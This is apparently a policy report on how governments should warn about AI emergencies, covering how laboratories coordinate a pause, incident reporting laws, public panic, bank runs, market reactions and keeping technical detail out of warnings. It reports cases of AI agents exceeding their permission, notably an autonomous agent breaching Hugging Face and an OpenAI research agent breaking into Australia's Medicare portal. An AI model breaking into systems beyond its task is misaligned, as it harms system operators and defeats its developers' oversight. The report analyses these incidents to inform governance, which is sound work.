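Rubinstein regarded his result as a paradox, and real executives would be unlikely to reason through 100 levels of doubt. The result also depends on the automatic confirmations. If Alder sends one email and Birch cannot reply, Alder can be 99 per cent sure that the email arrived, which is enough for it to pause. When Birch receives the email, it can expect Alder to pause. The game therefore suggests sending every laboratory one clear notice that lists the other recipients, instead of leaving the companies to reassure each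 other, but it is a poor argument that laboratories can never coordinate privately.

An enforceable order would change laboratories' incentives more than any message. If the penalty for disobeying is worse than the disadvantage of pausing alone, each laboratory has a reason to stop whatever its rival does. Common knowledge matters most when the pause is voluntary or the government's legal power is doubtful.

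It also matters whether laboratories can see each other comply. Customers notice when a product disappears, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has stopped training a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that this is why states would want to verify each other's compliance with a halt. After a public announcement, employees and suppliers know what a company is supposed to do and can report it if it carries on, but after a secret request they might not know that it had promised anything.

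### Bringing competitors together in private

Officials can create common knowledge among the laboratories without telling the public by briefing them all in one confidential meeting. Each executive sees the others hear the same facts and can ask whether they will stop. Full attendance is important because one absent company might make the rest doubt the plan.

At the meeting, competitors would also discuss withholding their products, which is risky under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Approval from officials is not enough either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*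 (1940), the court said that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had tacitly approved their scheme.

The Defense Production Act offers a partial solution. Its section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Officials can close a meeting to the public if it deals with secrets. But the attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and must publish that finding in the Federal Register, so the companies could keep the technical details private but not the existence of the agreement.

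This route can also be slow. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during COVID-19 for an agreement on medical supplies, which took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared an emergency. A government that wanted to use this route for AI would need to prepare the agreement in advance.

Congress could create a wider exemption. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests antitrust protection for companies that exchange safety information through a coordinator. The coordinator would pass reports of dangerous capabilities to working groups of agencies and companies, which would prepare defences before the information became public. The Federation notes that the Department of Homeland Security can exempt such groups from the usual rules on open meetings. It wrote the paper before President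 Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI reporting rules in 2025. Antitrust protection for sharing information might not cover an agreement to stop selling a model.

In an emergency, the safest course is probably for the government to explain the danger at the meeting and then order each company separately to stop. The companies would be obeying the government, so they would not need to agree on anything with one another. This works only if the government has the power to issue the orders, which it may not have for a model that its developer uses only inside the United States.

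### Hugging Face: a warning to an unknown developer

Private notice requires the sender to know whom to tell. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the same week it detected the intrusion. It described an attack run from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, and promised to contact directly anyone affected.

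In *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (20 July 2026), Axios called the Hugging Face breach one of the first documented attacks driven by an AI agent, but could not say whose agent it was. OpenAI found that same day that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the breach before the end of July, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

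Hugging Face could not have privately notified the right developer on 16 July, because it did not know which developer that was. Its public account of the attack could reach every laboratory at once and give any developer details to compare with its own logs, though the dates do not prove that it helped OpenAI to recognise its agents. A government that discovered a rogue agent of unknown origin would be in the same position. It could write confidentially to all the large laboratories, but it might miss the one responsible, particularly if the agent ran on a model that anyone could download.

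### The Australian Medicare breach

OpenAI knew about a breach in Australia before the victim did. One of its agents, which it had asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

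| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
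| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach, as does the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach from New York, where it is still 23 September |

OpenAI held the information for at least 29 days before telling the agency. According to ITPro, the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because a false report wastes its recipients' time. But the agency needed only a few days to confirm the flaw once its staff read the email, and the portal stayed online and vulnerable while OpenAI investigated. A short provisional warning in August would have let both investigate at the same time.

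The warning then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An email to a public inbox was a poor way to report a break-in at a government service, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive of his "extreme concern". Officials had rated the incident "low impact" because they found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. That rating suited an ordinary data breach, but it didn't account for what worried the prime minister, which was that an AI agent had chosen to break into a government system. A government that wants such reports to reach senior people quickly needs to rate what the AI did separately from the damage.

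Announcing the flaw before the portal went offline would have invited others to try it, which was a good reason not to tell the public. That reason was weaker for the next nine days. OpenAI had found activity involving several Australian government websites, so officials may have wanted time to check the others. Their messages also show concern about publicity. OpenAI had promised to disclose some incidents within six business days and others within 12, and on 18 September a member of the minister's staff asked whether the company would publish first. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Such an agreement can stop either side from surprising the other, but without an end date it also lets both put off an embarrassing announcement.

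### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A legal deadline could shorten delays like OpenAI's. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that controls critical infrastructure.

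| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State agencies may withhold trade secrets and records that would endanger security |
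| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets and security interests |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; ten for a death; two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Authorities must protect trade secrets and security interests |

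The EU's voluntary code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and the duties for those systems will matter little until then.

California's SB 53 gives developers the longest time to report an incident, but its narrow definition of an incident is a bigger limitation. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report even if the portal had been in California.

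When the deadline starts also matters. If a 72-hour limit had applied from 12 August, when OpenAI recorded the breach, its report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email. Under New York's wording, however, the company could argue that it was still determining what had happened. A legislature could prevent this by starting the time limit when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and letting it correct the first report later.

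All four sets of rules direct reports to a public authority. None requires a developer to warn the operator whose system its model has entered, although other laws, such as those on personal data, may. These rules protect the operator only if the authority passes the warning on. California's emergency office has to weigh trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity before it shares a report with other parts of government, which takes time that an operator under attack may not have.

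### The US guidance of October 2026

US agencies published voluntary guidance on 16 October, which NSA (2026) announced four days later. Its reporting practices list affected parties before the government and the public. Under the guidance, developers should notify anyone whose system an AI agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target. They should also give those organisations' security teams a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did, according to National Law Review. This would have been much more useful to the Medicare agency than a short email and an offer of a briefing.

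Developers should then meet any legal duty to report to the government and volunteer further details to two specialist centres, at NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain what the agent broke into and why it acted without permission, since the reason could help officials judge whether other models might do the same. The guidance also recommends sharing details with the public where appropriate and as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That wording makes it easy for a company to delay telling the public.

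A co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance is written for laboratories, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. His company sells security services to potential victims, and he overlooks the guidance's advice on notifying them, but he is right that operators also need instructions. He recommends that organisations keep their own access logs where an agent cannot alter them, and check the agent's account of its actions.

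NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. Operators need a similar channel for warnings from developers. A monitored telephone number and a named duty officer at each large agency or utility would cost little, and would have prevented the day and a half that OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread.

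## Estimating how markets and the public will react

Officials who want to delay a public announcement often say they fear panic. They use "panic" to mean several different reactions, each with its own causes.

Suppose the minister in the water example announces on television that an AI model can take over the control software at most water utilities. A family fills the bath and buys 20 litres of bottled water, which is sensible if the taps may stop. Other families do the same, and by evening the shops have run out. Investors sell shares in the company that makes the software. Some savers wonder whether their bank's software has similar flaws and withdraw cash. If no attack comes, some viewers will take the minister's next warning less seriously. Disaster researchers would not say that any of these people had panicked.

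| Reaction | What people do | When it does harm | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic | Flee without regard for others | People crush or abandon one another | Open exits and visible help |
| Justified self-protection | Store supplies, leave the area, disconnect devices | So many people act at once that roads or shops cannot cope | Specific advice on who should act and for how long |
| Bank run | Withdraw money before others do | A bank that could have paid everyone in time runs out of cash | Guaranteed deposits and central bank loans |
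| Fall in share prices | Sell shares that now look less valuable | Prices fall further than the facts justify, or sound companies cannot raise money | Precise facts about which companies are affected |
| Loss of trust | Ignore later warnings or doubt official accounts | A real danger follows | Prompt corrections and published reasons |

### How often people panic

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) reviews sociological research on panic. Writers have used the word to mean either extreme and groundless fear or flight in which people abandon even the strongest social norms, for example by leaving their young children behind. Such flight is very rare, and it usually involves a handful of people and ends quickly. Most people in a disaster are frightened but go on helping one another.

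Two radio broadcasts show how reports of panic can mislead. In 1938 an American network broadcast a play about an invasion from Mars as a series of news bulletins. Only about 12 per cent of the audience thought it might be real news, and the stories of mass flight came mainly from newspapers. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictional report of an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. Researchers surveyed the population and found that fewer than 10 per cent of listeners had believed the report, fewer than 1 per cent had done anything about it, and nobody had fled.

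People in real danger also behave better than films suggest. Quarantelli cites studies of a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a crush at a rock concert that killed 11. In both disasters, most people cooperated with one another.

*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists the conditions that usually have to coincide before people panic: they see an immediate threat of being trapped in a confined space, the escape routes are closing, flight seems the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. A television announcement about an AI model creates none of these conditions for someone at home. A failure of lights and signals in a crowded underground station might create all of them, but the staff on the platform would then matter much more than a minister's announcement.

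This evidence is limited because it comes mostly from fires, floods and similar events, in which people can see the danger and judge when it has passed. Quarantelli also explicitly excludes financial panics, so his findings are no evidence against a bank run.

Officials may overestimate the risk of panic and do harm as a result. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) describe how people in authority can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They draw on their research into the 2001 anthrax letters, among other examples, and call their argument "evocative, not definitive". In an essay for general readers, Clarke adds that officials and film-makers perpetuate the myth of the panicking crowd.

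Hurricane Katrina is an example of the third possibility. On 31 August 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looting instead. Many of the reports of violence that had alarmed officials later proved false or exaggerated. Fear of panic can also affect what a government says. In March 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked to play down the coronavirus "because I don't want to create a panic". Playing it down gave people less reason to prepare early.

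### Three Mile Island

Even without panic, many more people may act on a warning than officials intend. On Wednesday 28 March 1979, a reactor at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island nuclear plant lost cooling water and partly melted. That Friday, after a morning of conflicting reports, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool-aged children within five miles of the plant to leave. WHYY's *40 years later, the prospect of a Three Mile Island-related evacuation remains daunting* reports that some families had already begun packing on Wednesday.

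The advice covered roughly 3,400 people. A survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that 144,000 people living within 15 miles had left, or about 40 for every person the governor had advised to leave. They typically drove about 100 miles and stayed away for several days, often with friends or relatives. Later studies put the average radiation dose in the surrounding area below that of a chest X-ray, so in hindsight most of them could have stayed at home.

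On the Friday, however, nobody could assure them of that. Officials had disagreed in public about how much radiation was escaping, and over the weekend they discussed whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. More than four in five of the evacuees in the survey gave confusing information as one of their reasons for leaving. The governor had also told residents that radiation was a danger to a four-year-old but had given them little reason to think it was safe for a seven-year-old, and many parents cautiously assumed it was not.

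The evacuation at Three Mile Island was largely orderly, so it does not contradict the research on panic, but it shows that officials cannot assume that only the people they address will act. If a minister advised hospitals to store water because of an AI model, nursing homes, schools and households would probably store it too. The minister could reduce this excess by explaining why hospitals are different, for example that dialysis needs a continuous supply, but should still plan for the number of people who act to be several times the number advised to.

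People trying to protect themselves from a shortage can also make it worse. In May 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution. Drivers filled their tanks and sometimes spare containers, and more than 10,000 petrol stations ran dry, including some in places that the pipeline did not supply. Each driver had a good reason to buy early, since anyone who waited might find no fuel. Federal officials told people not to hoard, but complying meant accepting a personal risk for everyone else's benefit. A credible restart date would have given drivers a better reason to wait.

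### Why a bank run can be rational

A bank run works the same way, but faster. A bank with 100 customers who have each deposited £1,000 might keep £30,000 in cash and lend the rest as mortgages, which will repay at least £70,000 over time but would fetch only £40,000 in a quick sale. If 20 customers want their money today, the bank pays them from its cash and everyone else's money is safe. If all 100 want it, the bank has to sell the mortgages too and can raise only £70,000 in total, so the first 70 customers in the queue are repaid in full and the last 30 get nothing.

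A customer who expects a bank run should join it, even if the bank was sound before it began, because people at the back of the queue can lose their money. An announcement can start a run just by making each customer expect the others to withdraw. A guarantee can stop one by removing the risk of loss.

In September 2007, Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank that could no longer borrow in the financial markets, asked the Bank of England for support. The BBC reported the request on the evening of Thursday 13 September, before the authorities were ready to announce it. Customers queued outside branches the next morning and withdrew about £1 billion that day, while the bank's shares fell by 31 per cent. At the time, British deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000, so a customer with £35,000 could lose £3,300. The queues shrank after the chancellor,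 Alistair Darling, promised on the Monday to guarantee the bank's deposits.

The authorities had meant to announce their support for Northern Rock, though people often cite the case as a secret that leaked. Plenderleith (2012), in *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*, explains that Northern Rock had previously made public statements about its funding, so keeping the loan quiet risked misleading investors and breaking European rules. The leak disrupted the timing of the announcement. An orderly announcement might not have prevented the run, because without a guarantee it too would have alarmed customers.

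### The secret loans of 2008

A year later the Bank of England did keep its emergency lending secret. Halifax Bank of Scotland (HBOS) and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) were running out of money after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Plenderleith, a former Bank official whom its governing body asked to review the operation, gives the main figures:

| | HBOS | RBS |
|---|---|---|
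| First support | 1 October 2008 | 7 October 2008 |
| Largest amount | £25.4 billion | $25 billion and, later in the month, £29.4 billion |
| Final repayment | 16 January 2009 | 16 December 2008 |
| Public disclosure | 24 November 2009 | 24 November 2009 |

Together the two banks owed as much as £61.5 billion on 17 October 2008. The National Audit Office (2009) found that the Bank held more than £100 billion of collateral against the loans. The Treasury had promised to cover losses on up to £18 billion of the lending.

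The Bank was able to hide loans this large largely because it was already running a similar public scheme. It mostly lent the two banks Treasury bills in exchange for mortgages and other loans they could not sell. Many banks were getting Treasury bills the same way under the public scheme, so traders could not tell the secret bills from the others. Plenderleith doubts that the Bank could count on such good cover again.

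Very few people knew. Parliamentary convention called for Darling to tell the chairs of two select committees about the Treasury's promise in confidence, but he chose not to. When he explained the delay to the Commons, he cited the Bank's governor, Mervyn King. According to UK Parliament's *Chancellor makes statement on emergency bank loans* (2009), King thought the Bank should usually disclose such support only once conditions have improved enough to make that safe.

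The announcement had little effect on financial markets, which Plenderleith takes as support for the Bank's decision to wait. But the Bank had no regular procedure for deciding when secrecy was no longer needed, and it made the announcement partly because the National Audit Office was about to publish a report that mentioned the loans.

Critics reacted more strongly to the secrecy than the markets did to the loans. Prospect's *Mervyn turns a tidy profit* (2009) quotes one member of Parliament who called the affair "a shocking cover-up", although it adds that people familiar with London's money markets were unsurprised. Lloyds shareholders had a more specific objection. BBC News (2009) pointed out that they had to approve the bank's takeover of HBOS without knowing about the loans. They voted on 19 November 2008, six days after HBOS's borrowing reached its peak. Thousands later sued. In 2019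 the High Court found that the directors should have disclosed the support, but dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not shown that the failure to disclose it caused their losses.

The Irish Times' *Emergency loan revelation leaves no doubt UK banks were just hours from meltdown* argues that the reaction to the Northern Rock leak shows why the Bank had to keep the larger loans secret. The comparison supports secrecy, but less strongly than it seems to. On 8 October 2008 the government publicly offered to put new capital into the banks and guarantee some of their borrowing, which gave depositors reasons to stay calm that Northern Rock's customers didn't have a year earlier. Plenderleith says nobody can separate the effect of the secret loans from that of the public measures. Secrecy probably gave the banks a few vital days before the public rescue.

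Secret lending also suits a problem that a central bank can solve alone. HBOS needed money, which the Bank could supply without any help from depositors. But if an AI model can exploit software in thousands of organisations, they all have to install the fix, and an attacker may find the flaw independently before they do.

A deposit guarantee might also fail in an AI emergency. It promises customers that they will not lose their money, but people who fear that card payments are about to stop will want banknotes immediately. The Federal Reserve added about $50 billion in notes to its stocks before the Y2K date change for this reason. A government planning to announce a threat to payment systems would need a similar reserve early, because bank runs can happen quickly. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank customers using phones and computers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

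### Why a vague announcement can be worse than silence

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show mathematically how an honest public statement can leave rational people worse informed in practice. Suppose fund managers are estimating how much an AI emergency will reduce the value of bank shares. Each has some private research, and all hear the government's announcement. They want their estimates to be right but also close to everyone else's, because a manager who sells alone may lose clients.

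The model has three quantities:

- α is the precision of the public announcement. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a higher number means a smaller typical error.
- β is the precision of each manager's private research.
- r, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to match others. At 0 a manager cares only about the truth.

If the announcement suggests a figure y and a manager's own research suggests x, the manager's best choice is

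[αy + β(1−r)x] / [α + β(1−r)].

The factor (1−r) reduces the weight on private research. Each manager knows that the others have heard the announcement too, so it is a better guide to what they will do than anything the manager knows privately. The average squared distance from the truth, which is the loss to society in the model, is then

[α + β(1−r)²] / [α + β(1−r)]².

With β = 10 and r = 0.75, the results are as follows:

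| Announcement | Weight managers give it | Weight accuracy alone would justify | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Vague (α = 1) | 29% | 9% | 0.133 |
| Precise (α = 10) | 80% | 50% | 0.068 |

The vague announcement contains some information. If managers gave it only the 9 per cent weight it warrants, the loss would fall to 0.091, slightly less than under silence. The harm comes entirely from the extra weight managers give it, which spreads the government's error to everyone. Managers also overreact to the precise announcement, but it is accurate enough to help them despite this.

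Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model usually supports openness, although some readers had taken the paper as an argument for official silence. At r = 0.75, the value least favourable to openness, making a public statement slightly more precise does harm only if the statement is less than one eighth as precise as private information. If r is 0.5 or less, more precision never does harm. Svensson thinks central banks, which spend far more on data than any private forecaster, are very unlikely to fall below one eighth.

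The one-eighth rule applies to small improvements in an existing statement. A minister deciding whether to say anything needs a different threshold, β(2r−1), which Svensson also derives. In the example this is 5, so an announcement is worse than silence if it is less than half as precise as the managers' own research. In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accept his conclusions but point out that this threshold can be high when people care mostly about matching one another. At r = 0.95, an announcement would have to be nine tenths as precise as private information. In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) find that the original case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger if the authority can also act on the economy directly.

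In an AI emergency, whether a vague announcement helps depends mainly on how much the audience already knows. Households know almost nothing about a classified test of an AI model. If the precision of their private information is only 0.5, and the pressure to match others is the same, silence gives a loss of 2 and the vague announcement reduces it to about 0.81. The same words could therefore help households and mislead professional investors. A statement such as "an AI-related threat to the financial sector" would do badly with investors, because they would guess which banks it means and watch what everyone else guesses.

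The model also assumes that matching what others do has no value to society. That is reasonable for fund managers trying to outguess each other, but less so for utilities that need to disconnect together or laboratories that will pause only if their rivals do. In those cases, the formula understates the value of a public statement.

Finally, silence may not last. Svensson argues that keeping all information from the public is never really an option. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic supports him, since the company announced the order the same evening. If a leak gives investors the vague version, officials can no longer limit the loss to 0.10 by staying silent, and must choose between losses of 0.133 and 0.068.

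### Reading market reactions to AI news

Share prices react within minutes to announcements, even false ones. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion in value, then recovered within minutes once it was clear that the report was false. A government could not correct a mistaken AI announcement as easily, because reporters can see whether there was an explosion at the White House but cannot check the results of a classified test.

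A fall in market prices is not a harm in itself. If an AI model can break a company's main product, the company is worth less, and investors who buy its shares before the announcement pay too much. Officials should worry about a fall that is larger than the facts justify, or one that forces other investors to sell.

Economists try to measure the effect of news with an *event study*. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then see how much of its movement after the news this leaves unexplained. Suppose a bank's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day of an AI announcement, the market falls by 1 per cent and the bank's shares fall by 3 per cent. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the bank's, leaving 1.8 unexplained. If the shares often move by 1.5 points for no identifiable reason, the unexplained 1.8 is weak evidence that the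 announcement had any effect.

The most prominent AI announcements of 2026 are poor material for this method:

- **April:** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs on the same day became public about two days later. A fall in bank shares that week could reflect the model's abilities, the discovery that officials were alarmed, or unrelated news. Only the second would say much about how investors respond to a government warning.
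- **June:** The export-control letter reached Anthropic on a Friday, after the New York markets had closed. By Monday morning, investors had also read a weekend of commentary. Anthropic's own shares did not trade publicly. Amazon's did, but Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, a competitor in AI and the source of the warning, so a change in its price would be almost impossible to interpret.
- **September:** When the Australian prime minister announced the Medicare breach, the victim was a government agency and the developer, OpenAI, was privately owned. Neither had a share price that could fall.

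The percentages quoted for these events are a weak basis for predicting how markets would respond to a declared AI emergency, because none of the events was a declaration and none came with the shortages or failed payments that a real emergency might bring.

On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value, almost $600 billion, a fall too large to dismiss as ordinary market movement. Investors were reacting to cheap and capable models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by about 3 per cent. Nvidia regained almost 9 per cent the next day.

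Yet DeepSeek had released its R1 model a week earlier and had published the low training cost of its previous model in December. Over the weekend before the fall, its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Investors seem to have reacted less to new facts than to realising that everyone else was now paying attention, much as fund managers do in Morris and Shin's model. Officials who assume that prices already reflect a published technical finding could therefore be surprised by how markets react when a minister repeats it.

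### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The Cato Institute objected to Senator Sanders's speech, arguing that a false alarm could cause people to ignore a real emergency later. Tornado warnings are the best test of this because the US National Weather Service issues thousands of them and about three in four are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After accounting for differences such as the tornado's strength and the population in its path, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

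False alarms caused about as many casualties as earlier warnings prevented, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties simply by issuing warnings more readily and accepting more false alarms. If people responded the same way to AI warnings, a government could not reduce harm simply by lowering its threshold for declaring an emergency.

False alarms may not make people ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter observed casualties, not decisions, so they could not tell whether people had heard a warning and ignored it. In a study published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto asked more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States about their behaviour. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. However, people may claim in surveys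 to be more careful than they are.

People in Oklahoma can also learn from dozens of tornado warnings, while a country might have one AI emergency in a decade. A single false alarm would do little to make people habitually ignore warnings, but it could be the only thing they remember about AI emergencies. The officials involved might also become too cautious to issue the next warning.

It would often be hard to tell whether an AI warning had been false. If the utilities repair their software within two days of the minister's announcement and no attack follows, the warning may have worked, or there may never have been any danger. People still disagree about Y2K for this reason. Publishing the criteria and, once the repair is complete, some of the evidence would let outsiders judge which was the case.

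On 13 January 2018, during an exercise, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning that a ballistic missile was incoming and that this was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no prepared message for a false alarm. Researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that before the correction, people posting on Twitter mostly tried to understand, share and verify the warning. Afterwards, many wrote that they did not trust the authorities or would not know what to do in a real attack. An AI emergency plan should therefore include a withdrawal notice that officials can send as quickly as the warning.

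### What polls on AI can tell officials

Many people already worry about AI, so an announcement would not create that fear. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Around the same time, about four in ten Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. The breaches and shutdowns of 2026 may have increased concern since then.

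Trust in the government matters as much as fear, because people who doubt an official reassurance may do more than officials advise. In another Pew survey from 2025, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent did not. An administration may therefore need someone else to confirm its account, such as a technical body, an opposition legislator who has seen the evidence, or the affected company.

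These polls cannot predict how people would behave. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI could end humanity may still go to work as usual, and people with no opinion about AI may empty their bank accounts because the card machine at the supermarket has failed. Officials would learn more by showing a sample of people a draft announcement about an invented incident and asking what they would do in the next 24 hours. If many respondents who live outside the affected area say they would leave home or withdraw cash, officials can rewrite the announcement before they need it.

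## Keeping dangerous technical detail out of a public warning

Attackers read public warnings too, so before the minister in the water example goes on television, officials should check the draft for anything that would help someone carry out the attack. They can usually leave such details out and still warn the public, because the public often has no use for the details that would help an attacker most.

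### Three kinds of information hazard

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises because true information spreads. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists more than 30 types, and three of them matter most for a warning.

An *idea hazard* arises when people learn that something is possible. Once a country has tested a nuclear bomb, others know that one can be built. A *data hazard* arises when people obtain the specifics, such as the bomb's blueprint. An *attention hazard* arises when people learn which possibility is worth pursuing, even if the facts are already public. For example, a government that publicly ranks its own weaknesses helps attackers choose among many possible targets.

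Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An agency that suddenly stops publishing its test reports gives away more than one that always withholds them. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these hazards are, so his categories help officials sort the sentences in a draft but not decide whether to publish them.

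With AI, it can take very little work to get from knowing that something dangerous is possible to having the details needed to do it. Physicists who knew that a nuclear bomb was possible still had years of work to do. If a dangerous ability is already in a model that anyone can use, a person who hears about it may only have to ask. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training gave the model a request in the evening and had a working attack program the next morning. Officials therefore need to know who can use a model before they announce what it can do.

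### Rewriting a warning

Suppose a press officer drafts a warning of five sentences about the water software, here given the invented name AquaControl.

| Draft | Hazard | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| "In a government test, an AI model took over water control software without human help." | Idea | No change |
| "It used a flaw in the login page of AquaControl 7, and we are publishing the testers' instructions to the model." | Data | "The manufacturer is contacting every utility that uses the affected software." |
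| "Water is the country's weakest point, because most utilities would take days to notice an intruder." | Attention | Deleted |
| "Anyone could do the same with several models already on the market." | Idea and attention | "We have asked all the large AI developers to block requests of this kind." |
| "Utilities should install the repair when they can." | Very little | "Utilities should take control systems offline until they install the repair. Any utility that has heard nothing by 6 pm should call this number." |

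Attackers can learn from the first sentence that the takeover is possible, but an order to several thousand utilities would reveal much of that anyway, and people need a reason to take the order seriously. The location of the flaw belongs in the private notice to the utilities, because their engineers can use it and a television audience can't.

The drawback of deleting the third sentence is that voters may want to know why their utilities are so poorly defended, and the minister may be glad not to tell them. The government should publish that assessment once the utilities have fixed the problem.

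If officials only remove the dangerous technical details from a public warning, the warning will be vague, which can mislead investors and gives a utility manager nothing to do. Officials also have to add instructions.

They can test the draft by giving it to a few security researchers who have not seen the laboratory's report and asking them to find the flaw, while a second group looks for it without the draft. If the first group finds the flaw much sooner, the draft still contains too much detail.

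### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a substitute for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other at the University of Wisconsin. The natural virus did not spread between humans, but it had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

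The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, for advice. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board unanimously opposed full publication in December. The board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, it accepted the idea hazard and tried to prevent the data hazard. Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, report that besides worrying about terrorism, the board expected the details to draw more laboratories into the work, which would make an accidental release more likely.

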